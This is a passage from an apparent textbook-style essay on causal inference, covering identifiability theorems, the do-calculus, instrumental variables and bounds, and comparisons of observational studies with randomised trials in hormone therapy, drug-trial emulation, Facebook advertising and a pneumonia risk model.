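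*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general bound of this kind for systems of two-valued variables. For any learning method, the worst-case expected error under intervention is at least half the largest disagreement between two models that fit the data. The ambiguity in the theorem comes from combinations of causes that never occur without intervention, rather than from a hidden common cause, but more data likewise does not shrink the bound.

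The researchers also trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three handwritten digits, in which ink hue tracked digit size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures, but these had the same link between hue and size as the training pictures, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. When the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' answers differed from shape-based labels in 26 percent of cases, the same rate at which hue-based labels differ from shape-based ones. To establish which features a network was using, the researchers chose edits for which the remaining candidate explanations gave different predictions. This took 13.6 edits per picture on average, and the method assumes that the correct explanation is among the candidates.

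### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the coin models are typical. The paper follows Pearl in sorting questions into three layers. Questions about P(y | x) belong to the observational layer and questions about P(y | do(x)) to the interventional layer. The third layer contains counterfactuals, which compare what happened in a particular case with what would have happened to the same case under a different action. An example is whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it.

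A model's higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every model of the same variables that gives the same answers in the lower layer also gives the same answers in the higher one. If the interventional layer collapsed to the observational layer, an investigator could work out every effect from correlations. The causal hierarchy theorem is that for almost all structural causal models, no layer collapses to a lower one.

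We can treat each model as a point in a space with many dimensions, because a finite list of probabilities is enough to record everything the model implies, including its counterfactuals. "Almost all" means that the points at which some layer collapses have zero total volume in this space, just as a line has zero area. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is the model in which X is a fair coin and Y always equals X, where observations and experiments together determine every counterfactual.

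That exception concerns counterfactuals. There are no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention, and the proof has two cases. In the first, some of the variables are statistically dependent, and one can build a rival model in which a single hidden cause drives all of them and none affects another. The hidden-coin model is such a rival to the copying model.

If the variables are all independent, the rival model has to contain an effect that does not show up in the observed data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. In the original model, U₁ determines whether a patient receives a treatment and U₂ determines whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the rival model, patients receive the treatment when the two coins match. They recover if U₁ = 1, and also if they are treated while U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. Patients with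 U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1 never receive the treatment without intervention, because their coins differ, so nobody observes its effect on them. Treatment and recovery are therefore independent in both models, with probability 1/4 for each of the four combinations, even though the treatment has an effect in the rival. Treating everyone would give a recovery rate of 1/2 in the original model and 3/4 in the rival.

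Some statisticians distrust arguments from zero volume because such arguments depend on how one chooses to measure volume. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, gave a version of the theorem that avoids this choice. It uses a notion of closeness between probability distributions under which the "open" sets are exactly the hypotheses that data can verify. A hypothesis is verifiable in this sense if there is a series of tests whose probability of wrongly accepting it stays below a fixed limit at every sample size, and whose probability of accepting it when it is true approaches 1 as the sample grows.

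Ibeling and Icard proved that the cases in which experiments determine all counterfactuals form a "meager" set. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets, and a set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that doesn't overlap it. In this setting a meager set contains no open region, so even someone who could sample from every possible experiment could never verify an assumption that justified all counterfactual inferences. They also proved a simpler result, that observations never determine the effects of all interventions.

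Investigators can still learn about effects from observational data, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. It concerns whether observation determines the answers to all interventional questions when the investigator assumes nothing about causes except that some acyclic model exists. Once the investigator assumes a causal graph, adjustment and other methods can often recover a particular effect. Ibeling and Icard point out that observational data determine the whole model if every relation is linear, the disturbances are independent and none of them follows a normal distribution. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, treat the need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics as part of what defines the field.

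### How much the records leave out

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measured in bits how much information about interventions is missing from observations. The description length of a set of answers is the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. The gap is the length of the shortest program that prints the interventional answers, given the observational ones as input.

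One of Emadi's constructions arranges two-valued variables in a tree. The root is a fair coin flip, and every other variable copies its parent. An observer sees all 0s half the time and all 1s the other half, regardless of the tree's shape. Setting a variable to 0 also sets all its descendants to 0 and leaves the other variables unchanged, so experiments reveal the shape. Ten variables can form a billion different trees of this kind, so identifying the correct one takes about 30 bits of information, none of which observation provides.

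A denser construction has a root, m variables that copy it, and another m variables, each of which equals 1 only if the root and all the copies linked to it equal 1. Again the variables always agree under observation. Each of the m² possible links may be present or absent. For most choices of links, the interventional answers take about m² extra bits to describe, while the description of the observations has a constant length. With m = 10 there are 21 variables, and 2¹⁰⁰ models share the same observed distribution. If the links were chosen at random, a learner with unlimited observations would have at most one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of getting all the interventional answers right. Ten experiments would be enough if each gave the exact distribution under its intervention.

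Emadi built these families of models to make the gap large, so the figures are not estimates for ordinary data. The variables duplicate one another perfectly, and almost no combinations of values ever occur. If every combination has positive probability and the disturbances are independent, knowing the graph reduces the gap to a constant. But hidden common causes can prevent this. In another constructed family, the gap grows in proportion to the number of variables even for someone who knows the graph, including which pairs of variables share a hidden cause.

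### Randomisation

Randomisation avoids the problem by changing the system that produces the records. The investigator replaces the equation for X with a coin toss, or another source of chance independent of everything else in the model, and leaves the other equations alone. No arrow then runs into X from any cause of Y, so in the new records P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)), whatever the hidden causes are.

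Suppose an experimenter sets X to 1 in ten cases. If the copying model is correct, Y will equal 1 in at least eight of them with probability 0.93. If the hidden-coin model is correct, that probability is 0.05. Ten experimental cases would therefore usually show which model is correct, which no amount of observation alone can do.

Randomising X requires somebody to control it, which may be too expensive, unethical or impossible. Sometimes it helps to randomise a different variable. In Pearl's example, an experiment controls people's diet to learn how cholesterol affects heart disease. For this to work, diet must affect heart disease only through cholesterol, and cholesterol and heart disease must not be confounded unless the investigator can measure a variable that lies between them.

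Experiments also cannot settle most counterfactuals. Suppose half of all patients would recover only with a drug and the other half only without it. Half the patients in each arm of a trial would recover, as if the drug had no effect on anyone. Emadi uses the same structure to build models that predict the same result for every possible experiment but differ in what would have happened to individuals.

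### The front-door formula

When researchers cannot randomise X and have no record of a common cause of X and Y, they may still be able to estimate the effect of X on Y by measuring a variable that lies between them. Pearl's example is smoking (X), tar in the lungs (Z) and lung cancer (Y), with a genotype (U) that might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. The graph is X → Z → Y, with arrows from U to X and to Y. Researchers cannot block the back-door path through the genotype by adjusting for it, because it is missing from the data.

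The front-door criterion has three conditions:

1. Every route by which X affects Y passes through Z.
2. There is no back-door path between X and Z.
3. X blocks every back-door path between Z and Y.

Under these conditions one can compute the effect in two stages. Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so P(z | do(x)) = P(z | x). Tar and cancer are confounded through the path Z ← X ← U → Y, but adjusting for smoking blocks it:

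P(y | do(z)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The symbol x′ runs over both smokers and non-smokers. Multiplying the two stages and summing over the levels of tar gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The following figures are invented. Half the population has the genotype. Of those who have it, 80 percent smoke, against 20 percent of the others. Tar builds up in 90 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers. The risk of cancer is 5 percent, plus 10 points for tar and 20 points for the genotype. An investigator who cannot see the genotype records this:

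| | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 45% | 31% |
| Smokers without tar | 5% | 21% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 5% | 19% |
| Non-smokers without tar | 45% | 9% |

Overall, 30 percent of smokers and 10 percent of non-smokers develop cancer, a difference of 20 points. Half the population smokes, so the second stage gives

P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.25,

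P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.5 × 0.21 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.15.

Combining these with the effect of smoking on tar gives

P(cancer | do(smoking)) = 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.24,

P(cancer | do(no smoking)) = 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.16.

Smoking therefore raises the risk by 8 points, which is correct because smoking makes tar 80 points more likely and tar adds 10 points of risk. The front-door formula uses tar differently from ordinary adjustment, which would have been a mistake because tar is an effect of smoking. Adjusting for blood pressure in the drug example would be the same mistake.

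The formula relies on the strong assumption that smoking affects risk only through tar. If smoking also added 5 points of risk by another route, the true effect would be 13 points, but the formula would still give 8, and no one could detect the mistake from the four rows of the table. The formula also requires data on some smokers without tar and some non-smokers with it.

### What the do-calculus adds

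Many graphs fit neither the back-door nor the front-door criterion. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. An effect is identifiable if the rules can turn it into an expression with no do-operator. In each rule, W is a set of observed variables, possibly empty, and the condition refers to a graph with some arrows erased.

1. P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we erase the arrows into X. This rule adds or removes an observation.
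2. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we erase the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. This rule exchanges an action for an observation.
3. P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if X and W block every path between Z and Y after we erase the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. This rule adds or removes an action. If a member of Z is still an ancestor of something in W once the arrows into X have gone, the arrows into that member stay.

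Rule 2 generalizes the back-door idea. Erasing the arrows out of Z leaves only the paths that start with an arrow into Z, and if these are blocked, setting Z is equivalent to observing it. The front-door formula needs rules 2 and 3. Rule 2 replaces P(z | do(x)) with P(z | x) and P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), do(z)). Rule 3 then reduces P(y | do(x), do(z)) to P(y | do(z)), because smoking has no further influence on cancer once an intervention fixes the amount of tar.

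The calculus also applies to the fumigated oat fields, where last year's eelworm population is unknown. Pearl shows that the total effect of the fumigant on the yield is identifiable if the investigator measures the eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season. The effect would no longer be identifiable if an unmeasured factor influenced both the yield and the eelworms at the end of the season, but it would still be identifiable if the factor influenced both the yield and the eelworms just after treatment.

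In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules were sufficient to derive every identifiable effect. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, proved that they are, a property called completeness. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta, the paper notes, reached some of the same results independently. Shpitser and Pearl also give an algorithm that takes a graph and a question about an effect. It returns either a formula or a structure called a hedge, which proves that two models with that graph can produce all the same observations but different effects. The simplest case is the graph of the two coin models, in which X influences Y and a latent variable influences both.

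Because the algorithm is complete, if it finds a hedge, no other analysis of the same variables can produce a formula from the graph alone. Investigators then need another measurement, an experiment or a stronger assumption. But completeness does not make the graph correct, and a valid derivation from a wrong graph can give a wrong answer. Completeness also does not cover assumptions that a graph cannot express, such as an effect being linear.

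### Instrumental variables

Linearity can rescue an effect that the graph alone leaves undetermined. Let Y = bX + U, where U is unobserved and correlated with X. The slope of Y on X then differs from b. Now suppose there is an instrumental variable Z, which is correlated with X but not with U, and which affects Y only through X. Taking the covariance of each side of the equation with Z gives cov(Z, Y) = b cov(Z, X), because Z and U are uncorrelated, and therefore

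b = cov(Z, Y) / cov(Z, X).

A common instrument is random assignment in a trial where some patients do not follow their assignment. Suppose a trial offers a drug to a random half of its patients, and the others have no access to it. Of every 100 patients offered the drug, 80 take it and 56 of those recover, while 20 decline it and 6 of those recover. Of every 100 patients not offered the drug, 40 recover. The offer raises recovery by 22 percentage points and use of the drug by 80 percentage points, so the formula gives an effect of 0.22/0.80 = 0.275.

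In this design, 27.5 points is the average effect on patients who take the drug when offered it. Without linearity, or some other restriction on how patients respond, it need not be the effect in the whole population, because the trial contains no information about how patients who decline would have responded to the drug. Extending the figure to everyone assumes that they would benefit equally. The offer is also a valid instrument only if it affects recovery solely through the drug. If it also encouraged patients to look after themselves better, the estimate would include the effect of that self-care as well as the drug's.

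### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

An investigator who does not want to make such assumptions can report a range of possible effects. In the table for the coin models, X equals 1 in half of the cases, and 45 percent of cases have both X = 1 and Y = 1. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in the cases where X was already 1. In the other half, Y could then equal 1 in anywhere from none to all of the cases. So P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) lies between 0.45 and 0.95. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) lies between 0.05 and 0.55, and the effect of X lies between −0.10 and 0.90.

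These bounds require no causal graph, but they are wide. For two-valued variables, the range for the effect always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so the bounds can never establish that X has any effect.

An instrument narrows the range of possible effects. In the drug trial, 56 percent of the patients offered the drug took it and recovered. Another 20 percent declined it, and with it, all or none of them might have recovered. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug is therefore between 56 and 76 percent. The rate if nobody took it is 40 percent, as in the group without access. The drug's effect on the whole population is therefore positive, between 16 and 36 percentage points, provided that the offer affected recovery only through the drug. The data can sometimes show that this condition is false, because each arm of a trial gives its own range for the same quantity, and if those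 ranges don't overlap, the instrument is invalid.

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn an estimate. If a hidden trait raises the probability of recovery by g, with or without treatment, and its prevalence is d higher among treated patients than untreated ones, it adds g × d to the apparent effect.

Among the 700 patients discussed earlier, the drug raised recovery by 5.4 points after adjustment for sex. A hidden trait that raised recovery by 20 points could account for this entire benefit if it were 27 points more common among patients who took the drug than among others of the same sex. For comparison, men recovered about 20 points more often than women, and their share differed by 52 points between those who took the drug and those who did not. A hidden trait that affected recovery as much as sex and was about half as unevenly distributed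 would be enough to erase the benefit. The calculation cannot show whether such a trait exists, so someone who knows the patients and the disease has to judge how plausible it is.

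## How observational estimates compare with experiments

Researchers have sometimes estimated the same effect from both observational records and a randomised experiment, so the two estimates can be compared. A gap between them does not prove confounding, because the studies may have covered different people, started follow-up at different points or compared different treatments, and either result may be off by chance.

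### Hormone therapy and heart disease

In the 1980s and 1990s, doctors prescribed oestrogen to many women after menopause, often with a second hormone, a progestin. US prescriptions rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. The drugs relieve hot flushes and protect bone, and observational studies suggested that they also protect the heart. According to *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, a 1998 analysis that pooled these studies estimated that women on the combined therapy had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease of other women.

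One source of such estimates was the Nurses' Health Study, which has sent questionnaires to American nurses every two years since 1976. *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) followed 70,533 postmenopausal women for up to twenty years and counted 1,258 heart attacks and coronary deaths. After adjustment for age alone, women currently taking hormones had 0.54 times the risk of women who had never taken them. The users were leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for these and other risk factors raised the figure to 0.61, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64. For oestrogen with progestin, the adjusted figure was 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.85.

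The Women's Health Initiative then randomised 16,608 women to combined therapy or a placebo. The US National Institutes of Health stopped the trial in July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because breast cancer among the treated women had passed a safety limit, NEJM Clinician reported. The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease, which is the rate of new cases in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group, was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63). This suggests that the therapy increased heart disease by more than a quarter, whereas observational estimates had suggested that it prevented a third of cases.

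Confounding is the obvious explanation, since nurses who chose hormones may have been healthier in ways that no questionnaire recorded. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) examined a different explanation in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzing the nurses' records as a sequence of trials. In each one, they compared eligible women who started the combined therapy with those who did not. Like the randomized trial's investigators, they kept women in their original groups even if they later started or stopped the therapy. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) for the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) for the whole follow-up.

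An invented example shows how studying women already on a therapy can give a different result from studying women who start it. A coin toss decides which 1,000 women start the therapy and which 1,000 do not, so there is no confounding. Each group includes 100 women with fragile arteries, and only they have heart attacks. In the first year, the therapy raises the number of attacks among starters to 50, compared with 10 among non-starters. After that it has no effect, and each year a tenth of the fragile women who have not yet had an attack have one. In the second year, 5 of the 950 remaining starters and 9 of the 990 remaining non-starters therefore have attacks. An investigator who enrols these remaining women at the start of the second year and follows them for that year will find that users have 0.58 times the risk of non-users, although the therapy caused 36 extra attacks over the two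 years.

This is selection bias, because women whom the therapy harmed early have left the comparison. The original analysis of the nurses was open to a similar bias. Grodstein's team took each woman's hormone use from the questionnaire at the start of a two-year period, so a woman who began treatment a month later and had a heart attack before the next questionnaire counted as a non-user. Grodstein and colleagues warned that they could conclude little from their data about the first months of use.

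The women also differed, since most of those in the trial began treatment long after menopause. In the reanalysis, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could explain most of the disagreement. Their reanalysis used data from the same nurses, so it could not adjust for anything the questionnaires had missed, yet it still found the early rise in risk. This is good reason to doubt that hidden confounding caused most of the gap. It is not conclusive, because the intervals are wide and the researchers knew the trial's result before they began.

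Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, reviewed comparisons of the two kinds of study and likewise found that they agree on an early rise in heart disease. A separate question is the timing hypothesis, which holds that the therapy protects women who start it soon after menopause. The 2026 review *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* traces that hypothesis to subgroup analyses of the trial, which are weaker evidence than the trial's main comparison. Bhupathiraju, Grodstein and colleagues (2017), in *Hormone Therapy Use and Risk of Chronic Disease*, suggest hormone formulation as another possible reason the results differed.

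### Emulating drug trials with insurance records

Epidemiologists now call Hernán's approach target trial emulation. The investigator describes the trial that would answer the question, including who may enter, what they receive and when follow-up begins, then imitates each part with existing records. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded by the US Food and Drug Administration, tried to emulate 32 drug trials using three databases of American insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss report the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023).

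The team chose trials that seemed possible to imitate with claims data, and registered each protocol before looking at outcomes. They compared patients who had just started one drug with patients who had just started another, which avoids studying only those who survived the early months of treatment. They then matched the groups by propensity score, the estimated probability that a patient with given characteristics receives the first drug instead of the second. Matching on this score adjusted for more than a hundred variables together.

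After seeing how the emulations had gone, the researchers divided them into 16 that followed the trial's design closely and 16 that did not.

| | All 32 | Closer emulations | Other emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between database and trial estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be sampling error | 75% | 88% | 69% |

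The correlations are fragile, since removing one or two outlying pairs moved the overall figure to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. Individual trials are more informative about what went right or wrong. These are five of them, with hazard or risk ratios below 1 favouring the drug under test:

| Trial | Condition treated | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
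| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| PLATO | Acute coronary syndrome | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

In the unadjusted records for LEADER, the drug appears to prevent 43 percent of cardiovascular events. Adjustment cuts this to 18 percent, close to the trial's 13. Matching removes most of the error, which was confounding by variables the insurers had recorded. In HORIZON-PFT, adjustment turns an apparent slight harm into a benefit.

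Confounding probably remained after adjustment in the observational estimate for SAVOR-TIMI. The trial compared a diabetes drug with a placebo. Nobody takes a placebo in ordinary practice, so the researchers making the observational estimate used patients on another diabetes drug instead. That drug belonged to a much cheaper class, and they expected its users to be poorer, a difference that claims data capture badly.

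The IMPACT results probably disagree for a different reason. Patients entering that trial had to stop their usual maintenance treatment, and stopping can cause temporary flare-ups. Not all patients in the databases had just stopped a treatment. The trial and the emulation therefore compared different things, and adjusting for patients' characteristics would not make the comparisons the same.

In the database study that attempted to reproduce the PLATO trial, the unadjusted estimate matched the trial's result exactly, and adjustment made the match worse. Patients in the trial began treatment in hospital, where insurers do not record which drugs patients take. The database study could only start with the first prescription after discharge, so it missed patients who died in hospital and any early benefit of treatment. The exact match before adjustment may therefore be due to two errors that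 cancelled, so agreement with a trial does not by itself show that an observational estimate is unbiased.

Chance can also make results disagree, even between trials. Two of the trials, EINSTEIN DVT and EINSTEIN PE, had almost identical designs, but their hazard ratios were 0.68 and 1.12, with wide intervals. The corresponding database estimates were 0.75 and 0.67. The second emulation failed by the project's criteria, though its estimate of 0.67 was close to the first trial's 0.68.

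The team checked for confounding directly by examining 35 control outcomes for which earlier research suggested what result to expect. Neither drug in the TRITON-TIMI trial should affect hospital admissions for pneumonia, for example, but one group of patients had 0.83 times the admission rate of the other (0.73 to 0.95), a sign that the groups still differed in health. Results matched expectations for 29 of the 35 outcomes. The check is imperfect, because five of the six emulations with an unexpected result still agreed well with their trials.

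The researchers knew the results of 30 of the trials before they started. The other two trials were still running, so the team had to predict their results. Both predictions were close. The team predicted 0.91 for the first trial, where the result was 0.98, and 1.35 for the second, where it was 1.28. However, the second trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any reasonable prediction would have agreed with it.

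Heyard and colleagues, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, studied 29 of the pairs and found that three design differences accounted for much of the variation: starting treatment in hospital, stopping maintenance treatment on entry, and using drugs with delayed effects. A delayed effect matters because patients in ordinary practice often stop taking a drug sooner than trial participants do.

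The sorting into closer and less close emulations is open to suspicion because it was done after the results. In a review published in May 2026, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, Wang, Tang and colleagues applied the same criteria to a larger collection of 106 emulation-trial pairs from 49 studies, with 29 of the pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closer emulations. The emulation's estimate divided by the trial's averaged 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), so there was almost no bias on average, but the ratio fell below 0.70 or above 1.43 in 17 percent of pairs. Two emulations of one group of trials used records in which 98.8 percent of patients were men, against 66 percent in the original trial, and both matched poorly. If a drug works differently in men and women, such a mismatch makes the estimates differ even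 without confounding.

These figures may overstate how well emulation works. Only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, and in almost every case the investigators already knew the trial's result, so some unsuccessful attempts may not have been published. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hemkens and colleagues of observational analyses that were published before the corresponding trials. Those analyses tended to exaggerate the benefits of treatment, by a factor of 1.31 for mortality, but the study made only 16 comparisons, and most of the analyses had not been designed to imitate a trial. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which combines 29 reviews, similarly found that observational estimates agreed well with trials on average but were unreliable individually. The median ratio of observational to trial estimates was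 0.92, but 43 percent of the differences counted as extreme.

### Advertising on Facebook

In the drug studies, the effects of confounding are hard to separate from those of differences in study design. In advertising, researchers have been able to get both observational and experimental estimates from the same campaign. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 randomised experiments that advertisers ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and included 7.3 million users.

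Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, who could see the campaign's ads, or a control group, who could not. Comparing the two groups gives the experimental estimate. In the median campaign, 77 percent of the test group saw at least one ad. For the observational estimate, the researchers compared users in the test group who saw an ad with those who did not, as if the advertiser had run an ordinary campaign without a control group.

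Those two kinds of user differ because Facebook chooses who sees an ad. It runs an auction for each opportunity to show one, and the winner depends partly on how likely the user is to respond. People who would probably have bought the product anyway are therefore more likely to see the ad. People who spend more time online also have more chances to see ads and to buy things. Selecting users by predicted response tends to increase both the imbalance between the groups and the difference that imbalance makes to the outcome, which are the two factors in the confounding error.

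The researchers could adjust for over 5,000 features of each user, more than most advertisers could obtain. These features included age, interests, recent purchases from the advertiser and Facebook's predictions of how the user would respond. One method grouped users with similar propensity scores and compared exposed with unexposed users within each group. The other, double machine learning, trained one model to predict who would see the ad and another to predict who would respond, then looked for a relation between the two models' prediction errors. Both methods used deep neural networks to make their predictions.

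Lift is the percentage by which ads increase an outcome. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The medians from double machine learning are about three to five times the experimental medians, and those from propensity scores are six to thirteen times as large. An advertiser who needs a 20 percent increase in sales to cover a campaign's cost would pay for it based on an estimate of 24 percent, and would lose money if the true increase was 5 percent.

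Most of the alternative explanations that complicated the medical cases do not apply here. Both estimates cover the same campaign, period, outcome and pool of eligible users, and with millions of users per experiment, chance cannot account for errors of this size across hundreds of campaigns. The remaining explanation is confounding that the adjustment failed to remove, either because the models were inadequate or because necessary variables were missing. Gordon and colleagues call this failure "more of a 'data problem' than a 'model problem.'" They note that Facebook does not keep the details of each auction, such as which ads competed and what the system knew about the user at the time, and they cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who built his own system for bidding on ads, kept these details and recovered the experimental result from observational data.

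Both methods had smaller errors on campaigns aimed at new customers than on those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. Errors were also smaller when a smaller share of the test group saw an ad. The sample contains only advertisers who chose to run experiments, so the typical error may differ for other advertisers.

The comparison with RCT-DUPLICATE suggests that the number of recorded variables matters less than how people come to be treated. A hundred characteristics were often enough when doctors were choosing between two drugs for similar patients, but even thousands were too few when an automated auction had selected likely buyers using information it then discarded.

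### Asthma and pneumonia

Predictions helped decide who saw an ad on Facebook, whereas in a well-known medical case, treatment decisions affected what a prediction model learned. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

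One of the methods produced readable rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

Some invented numbers make the danger plain. Suppose 95 percent of asthmatic patients receive intensive care and 5 percent of those die, while 30 percent would die without it. The death rate among asthmatics is then

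0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.0625,

or about 6 percent. A model that predicts 6 percent is right. If a hospital reads this as low risk and sends all its asthmatic patients home, 30 percent of them die.

Testing the model on new patients would not have exposed the problem. When Caruana's team returned to the data two decades later, they trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. Doctors had treated both groups the same way, so the link between asthma and lower risk helped prediction in both. The team's best model also learned this link, and it scored 0.857 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

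The mistake here is using P(death | asthma), which already includes the benefit of intensive care, to decide whether to provide that care. The hospital needs to know P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)), and its records contain few, if any, asthmatics who went home. This is not back-door confounding between asthma and death. Asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents deaths, so care lies on a path from asthma to death, much as blood pressure lay between the drug and recovery in an earlier example.

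Adding the level of care to the model would introduce ordinary confounding. Doctors tend to send the sickest patients to intensive care, so unless the records captured everything the doctors saw, intensive care could appear to raise the risk of death. An experiment would avoid this, but Caruana's team note that it is usually unethical to randomise patients' care to get better data. Their claim that asthmatics would fare much worse outside hospital therefore rests on medical knowledge rather than a trial.

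The researchers on the original project rejected their most accurate models, which were neural networks. They could easily have corrected the networks for asthma, but they could not inspect them to find out what else they had learned. If pregnant women also received prompt treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues instead used a model that adds up separate contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features, so that a doctor can inspect each one. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk in this model, and they suspected the same cause. An expert can delete such a term or reverse its sign, but must supply the corrected value because the data do not contain it.

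Whether the model needs correcting depends on its use. In the 2022 talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana called the uncorrected version a good model for health insurers. An insurer uses the model to predict outcomes, like the police chief who planned patrols by ice cream sales. A hospital deciding whom to admit changes the care that patients get, so it is in the same position as the council that hoped to cut crime by closing the shops.

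## What counts as an intervention

A hospital that wants to know P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)) first has to decide what treatment at home involves. Patients might go home with antibiotics and a daily visit from a nurse, or with nothing, and the death rates would presumably differ. Defining do(x) as replacing one equation with a constant assumes that "set X to x" names a definite change. It also assumes that somebody could make the change without altering any other mechanism, and that the means of changing X has no other effects. Philosophers, epidemiologists and economists have disputed these assumptions, and decision theorists disagree about whether a person's own choice meets them.

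### Separable mechanisms

The derivation of the adjustment formula assumed that men and women respond to a drug in the same way whether they choose it or a doctor imposes it. The general assumption, called modularity, is that one can replace any equation in a model without altering the others. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and James Woodward defended modularity in *Independence, Invariance and the Causal Markov Condition* (1999). On their view, each equation in a correct causal model represents a distinct mechanism, and two mechanisms are distinct only if it is possible in principle to disrupt one and leave the other intact.

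Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects that many systems are not built this way. One of her examples is a car's carburettor, where the shape of a single chamber affects several of the relations that govern the flow of fuel. An engineer who reshapes the chamber to change one relation also changes the others. Cartwright holds that each relation is still causal.

Defenders of modularity can reply that such a model is incomplete. If it included the shape of the chamber as a variable, reshaping the chamber would be an ordinary intervention on that variable, and the equations would stay the same. This reply makes modularity a requirement for a good model, but a particular model of an economy or a patient may not meet it. Someone who draws two arrows without noticing that both depend on the same part will calculate the wrong effect.

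### Ideal interventions and real policies

Cartwright also objects that do(x) describes an ideal change to a single variable, whereas a real policy may change many things at once, some of them unforeseen. Pearl (2018) replies in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that the framework can handle such a policy as long as the model describes all the changes. He adds that scientists often want to know the effect of an ideal change even when nobody can make it. For example, a law can ban cigarette advertising but can't simply stop people smoking. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it is a stable biological fact that they can apply to other countries and policies.

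In the invented example of smoking and tar, smoking raised the risk of cancer by 8 points for everyone, and half the population smoked. Suppose an advertising ban would cut the share of smokers to 40 percent. The predicted cancer rate is then

0.4 × 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.192,

compared with 0.20 before the ban. If tobacco companies responded by cutting prices, fewer people might give up, but the 8 points would still apply to those who did. If the companies responded by putting more tar in their cigarettes, the effect of smoking would itself change, and the old figure would be useless. Cartwright's worry is about responses of this second kind. Pearl's answer deals with them only if somebody has thought to put them in the model.

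### Obesity and the means of changing it

In *Does obesity shorten life?* (2008), Hernán and Taubman argued that the causal question in observational studies of obesity and mortality is unclear because the studies do not specify how anyone would change people's body mass index. Different methods might lead to different death rates even if they produced the same index.
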